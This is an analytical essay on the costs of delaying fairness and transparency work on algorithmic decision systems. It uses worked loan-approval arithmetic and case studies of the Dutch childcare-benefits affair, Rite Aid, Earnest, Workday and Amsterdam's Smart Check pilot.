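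The vendor can undo either fix without telling the bank. *Auditing a Moving Target* distinguishes version drift, where the model stays the same but the provider changes its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model. Providers decide on these changes alone and announce them, if at all, in documents they can edit at any time. The paper cites researchers who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again three months later. The models' answers to mathematical problems, sensitive questions and coding tasks had changed markedly, although OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. After such a change, the bank's instruction would still be in the prompt, but the old test results would no longer show that it worked. If the vendor withdrew the underlying model, the bank would lose its fine-tuned copy but could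 reuse its examples and tests on a successor.

The bank can reduce the risk by using a fixed version where the vendor offers one, and by repeating its test of 1,100 paired questions before changing versions. A smaller daily test would catch large, sudden changes. If the chatbot normally treats the two questions differently in 2 of 100 pairs, a rise to 10 would stand out, but a rise to 4 could easily be chance.

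When a vendor supplies the loan decisions, the bank's options depend on whether it also receives the scores. If it does, it can still move the cut-offs, subject to the same legal limits. If it receives only "approve" or "refuse", it cannot tell which refused applicants came close to approval. To raise group B's true positive rate from 80% to 90%, it would then have to approve a random half of the 480 people the system refuses. That would add 60 repayers and 180 defaulters, and cost the bank 660 units. Lowering the cut-off would add the same number of repayers but only 40 defaulters, and cost 100 units. Before it signs a contract for such a system, a bank should therefore insist on receiving the scores, even if it has no plans to change the cut-offs.

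## What postponement has cost, and to whom

In the loan example, a complaint led the bank to test its model two years after release. Suppose that 1,000 people from group B applied each month, and that the bank could have lowered their cut-off at the start. Over those two years, it turned away 1,440 people who would have repaid their loans, but also spared 960 others debts they could not have repaid. The lower cut-off would have cost the bank 100 units of profit a month, so the delay left it 2,400 units ahead, before paying for any repair, lawyer or penalty.

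A single total would hide the fact that different people bear different parts of the cost:

| Who bears the cost | What it consists of | Who counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Repairs, legal fees, penalties, a withdrawn product | Its accountants |
| Organisation using the system | Decisions to redo, compensation, a tool it can no longer use | Its accountants, and public auditors if it is part of the state |
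| People judged by the system | Lost money, jobs or time, debts, false accusations | Often nobody, unless a court or government orders compensation |

An organisation that builds its own system bears the costs in both of the first two rows, as the bank does and the Dutch tax administration did.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration looked for childcare benefit fraud with the help of a model that scored applications for risk. The country's data protection authority later found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair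 in 2021.

Nobody required the scores to treat citizens and non-citizens alike, or the administration to tell parents what they had done wrong. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years establishing the facts. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the benefits service and now the state secretary in charge of the recovery, wrote in a memo that the service had acted culpably towards a few hundred parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside.

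The government's own figures come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of its answers to the lower house of the Dutch parliament:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total spent on the recovery up to the end of 2025 | About €6.9 billion |
| Main compensation paid to parents by then | Just over €1.7 billion |
| Expected total by the end of the recovery | No more than €11.6 billion |
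| Parents recognised as victims by the end of 2025 | 43,753 |
| Average main compensation per recognised parent | About €40,400 |

About a quarter of the money spent so far was main compensation. The rest paid for other schemes, such as clearing parents' debts, and for running the operation. The expected total is about €265,000 per recognised parent, more than six times the average main payment. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for processing nationality data in a discriminatory way, which is a very small part of what the affair has cost.

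The bill is also a poor measure of the harm. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources who had worked closely on the assessments. They said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. That would total at least €600 million, which the ministry is not reclaiming. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament, Palmen accepted that the reports had rightly raised questions.

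The recovery organisation also made the opposite mistake when its quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom a full assessment later recognised as victims. Like the bank, it had to sort people into two groups using incomplete information. Its staff assembled each parent's file from several systems, and some files ran to more than a thousand pages. In 2025, preparing a file for a parent or lawyer took 91 days on average.

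Slow decisions then led to more litigation. By the end of 2025 courts had ordered the organisation 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times. The government had aimed to finish the financial recovery by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government now expects to miss that target, and that Palmen put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million.

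Money has not repaired some of the damage. Members of parliament asked how many victims had received enough help to get on with their lives, and the government replied that it could not give a number. The government had also promised to review the cases in which child protection authorities removed victims' children from their homes. That review is not going ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), which describes two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who had only recently come home from a foster family. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children, and the following week Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

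A missing fairness requirement was not the only cause of the harm. As officials and courts applied the law at the time, a parent who made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit. Officials also labelled parents as guilty of intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of normal repayment plans. Suppose the model had sent 1,000 families into this process, 700 of them with a migration background. A fairer model might have reduced the 700 to 400, but the process would still have ruined 1,000 families. A requirement to give reasons might have helped more, because a parent who knew which receipt was missing could have sent it.

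### Two American settlements

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of using the technology without reasonable safeguards. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, although the vendor had disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy in its contract, and had not tracked false alerts afterwards. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, all for a single image in its database.

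Rite Aid staff who received alerts followed customers, ordered them to leave or called the police. The FTC said that one employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. It also found that false alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, saying that the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier.

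The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. Rite Aid did not have to compensate customers. Its failure to track false alerts would have made it hard to work out whom to pay, and so saved the company money at its customers' expense.

In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. One model had used the rate at which former students of an applicant's college defaulted on their loans, which counted against Black and Hispanic applicants. Upstart's monitorship, described earlier, also began with a dispute over data about colleges. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had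 given rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for its decisions. The settlement requires the company to test its models and report to her office. The case never went to trial, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Whether Earnest would have saved money by testing early depends on how likely it was to be caught. Suppose the tests would have cost $100,000. Suppose also, as in the earlier deferral example, that the company had a 50% chance of abandoning the project and valued a dollar spent later at 80 cents. Avoiding a $2.5 million payment would then justify the tests only if the chance of having to pay, should the project go ahead, were above 10%. Many lenders might reasonably have guessed it was lower.

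The settlement amount is also not an estimate of what applicants lost. If Earnest refused an applicant because of her college but sent her a letter blaming her credit history, she might have spent a year trying to improve her credit, and any settlement money she later received would not give her that year back.

### Workday's unfinished lawsuit

Workday sells software that employers use to recruit and manage staff. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued the company, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used the software and had never been hired. HR Dive reports that some rejections arrived almost at once or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a program had made them.

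One of the disputed tools compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and rates the match from "strong" to "low". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The judge held that they shared a central question, whether the tool put older applicants at a disadvantage. More than 15,000 people have joined.

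Workday calls the claims false. It says that its customers control their own hiring, and that its software considers only qualifications and undergoes rigorous tests for harm to protected groups. In November 2026 it asked the court to break up the group of older applicants and to refuse to let others sue as a class. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

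- More than 11,500 organisations use the software, and each decides which features to switch on.
- There is no evidence that the tools scored most of the people who joined.
- The applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it.
- Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

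The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail whatever software an employer uses. Suppose a feature reduced older applicants' chances of an interview from 5 in 100 to 3 in 100. Someone who applied 100 times would report about 95 failures without the feature and 97 with it. These accounts would look similar, although the feature had removed two in five interviews. Only data on many applicants, including their ages, could settle the question.

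Workday has such tests, but the applicants cannot see them, because a judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and that the tests were for legal advice, not business use. They advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing for the same reason. A company that used the results to decide whether to release a product might find it harder to claim this protection. The bank's own fairness requirement works that way, so the ruling could favour tests that nobody uses to improve a product.

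The court has not decided whether the software discriminated. In June 2026 the judge let the claims under California law and a disability claim proceed, but dismissed a race-based claim about unequal effects. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claim (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The next hearing is on 9 March 2027. Counting the case as a cost of postponed fairness work would assume what the applicants still have to prove. If Workday tested its tools as thoroughly as it says, the case would instead be an example of early testing that did not prevent a lawsuit.

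A missing transparency requirement has made it hard for both sides to establish who belongs to the age group. Members have to show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, but applicants usually cannot find this out. If employers had told each applicant which features they used, many of the 15,000 could have checked whether they belonged before they joined. Instead, the parties are still arguing about who belongs more than three years after the suit began.

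### What a list of scandals can prove

These cases do not prove that neglecting the requirements early leads to disaster. The studies of practitioners found that most machine learning teams neglect them, so most scandals would involve neglect even if it made no difference.

Suppose 1,000 systems enter use, 800 from teams that put off fairness work and 200 from teams that did it early. If 5% of the systems in both groups caused a scandal, 40 of the 50 scandals would involve postponement. Although the groups failed at the same rate, a reader who saw only the scandals would conclude that postponement was to blame. If early work halved the risk, the second group would have 5 scandals instead of 10, and the list of scandals would look much the same. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often careful teams fail, and their failures seldom make the news.

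The cases also do not show that anyone deliberately postponed the work. Going by the public record, Rite Aid and the Dutch tax administration may never have considered testing their systems for unequal errors.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of what the Dutch tax administration had not. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to wrongly investigate fewer welfare applicants. Caseworkers chose which applications to investigate, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced, and payments may be late during an investigation.

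The new model was to replace the caseworkers' first selection. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions are easier for people to understand. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The team also tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and wrote down its definition of fairness, that the burden of wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups.

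The city also asked for outside opinions. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's own data protection bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city responded by cutting the number of variables and removing age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop the project, arguing that the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

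In May 2022 the team tested the model for bias. It also tested the caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The results changed from one stage to the next:

| Who chose the applications | People more likely to face a wrongful flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants and men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch applicants |
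| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals, women, and applicants with children |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team reweighted the training records, as with the loan model described earlier, so that applicants with non-Western nationalities who had made significant errors counted for less and those with Western nationalities counted for more. In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at the same rate and was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

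The pilot ran from April to July 2023, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications while staff reviewed the same ones. The city had built it to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed a closer look. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. Journalists who analysed the data also found a bias against applicants with children, a group the city had not checked.

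The team could not establish from the pilot why the bias changed direction. The model may have learned from an unrepresentative group, since the 3,400 past investigations covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants. The bank would have the same problem if its model learned only from approved loans. The new weights might also have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023. Although the team could see how the model scored each person, they could not tell in advance how its errors would be distributed among the next 1,600.

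Chance may have contributed too. If 400 of the applicants belonged to one group and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everybody, random variation could produce a gap of up to about 3.4 percentage points between that group and the rest. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project.

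The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had hoped the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, which would have repaid the cost in under three months. Caseworkers are choosing applications again, with the biases the city measured in 2022. The city has promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

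### Two readings of the pilot

Critics of the project can argue that the early requirements failed. The city chose an interpretable model, tested it for bias, consulted outsiders and published an entry in the register, but the system was still unfair when used on real applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, says the city used everything in the standard toolkit for responsible AI on "fundamentally a bad idea". He had warned that reweighting by nationality would not ensure fairness for smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. If he is right, another year of tuning would have moved the bias elsewhere.

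The Participation Council's objection about fraud rates also holds for more accurate models. If 3% of 1,600 applicants were committing fraud, that would be 48 people. A model that found 40 of them and wrongly flagged only 10% of the other applicants would flag 155 honest people, so four out of five people it flagged would be innocent. The city was looking for serious mistakes as well as fraud, and these are more common, so its real figures should have been better. But the city could have used this calculation in 2022, before the model had scored anybody, to work out how accurate the model needed to be.

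Defenders of the project can argue that the requirements worked, because they let the city discover the failure before the model took over. Staff compared the model with the caseworkers on two measures they had chosen in advance, bias and accuracy, and it failed on both. The pilot lasted four months, whereas Rite Aid used its system for about eight years without tracking false alerts, and the Dutch tax administration accused parents for six years. The €535,000 also paid for the city's first measurement of its caseworkers' bias.

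The defenders have the better case on the value of testing, but that case rests on the pilot, not on the earlier work. By spring 2023 the model had an acceptable bias test result and several approvals. If the city had released it then, it would have put a biased system into use with good documents to support it. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and better selection among its advantages, and it doesn't mention the pilot's results.

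The bank could run the equivalent of the pilot by using a new model beside its loan officers for a few months, with the power to stop if the error rates diverged. A bank that skipped this step because of a good offline test would make the mistake Amsterdam avoided. Even with that power, stopping may be hard. Groot Wassink said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm. Dutch politicians had an unusually strong reason to be careful after the childcare-benefits affair, and a city without that history might have given the team its extra year.

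Ending the project was not clearly fair either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that returning to the caseworkers also means choosing a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. One answer is that a single model applies the same bias to every application, though this also makes the bias easier to measure. The city was able to test Smart Check in a few months, while its report on the caseworkers is still not finished.

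Who gains from the city's decision to stop depends on whether the caseworkers or the model would have done worse. If the caseworkers wrongly investigate more people than an improved model would have, the decision harms those they wrongly investigate. If the model had kept its pilot performance, the city would have spent more money and harmed the extra people it flagged.

### Cases that nobody hears about

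The public knows about these cases because somebody had the means to uncover them. Journalists and lawyers pursued the Dutch files, and regulators could demand documents from Rite Aid and Earnest. Amsterdam released several versions of its model after journalists made a public records request. Private companies don't have to answer such requests. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs, but it could do so only because people who knew the project talked to its reporters. A firm that quietly drops an unfair model leaves no public trace, even though dropping it is what critics would want.

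The public record leaves out harm that nobody detects and early tests that succeeded, so it makes postponement look less harmful and early work less useful than they are. The failures of careful public bodies are unusually visible because those bodies are the ones that publish.

What earlier work would have cost is also seldom recorded. Smart Check is the only case here with a figure, the city's estimate of €500,000, which covers both building and testing the model. No comparable figure exists for the childcare benefits case. If proper tests of the tax administration's model would have cost €1 million, for example, the ratio of the €11.6 billion bill to that sum would be 11,600 to 1, far above the 200 to 1 that software engineers have argued about for decades.

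The ratio would still be a poor guide to the next project, because it compares an assumed cost with one of the worst outcomes on record. If one such system in 10,000 led to a bill that large, and early tests would always have prevented it, the tests would save an average of €1.16 million per system, barely more than they cost. If the rate were one in 100, they would save €116 million. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because nobody has counted how many such systems governments run.
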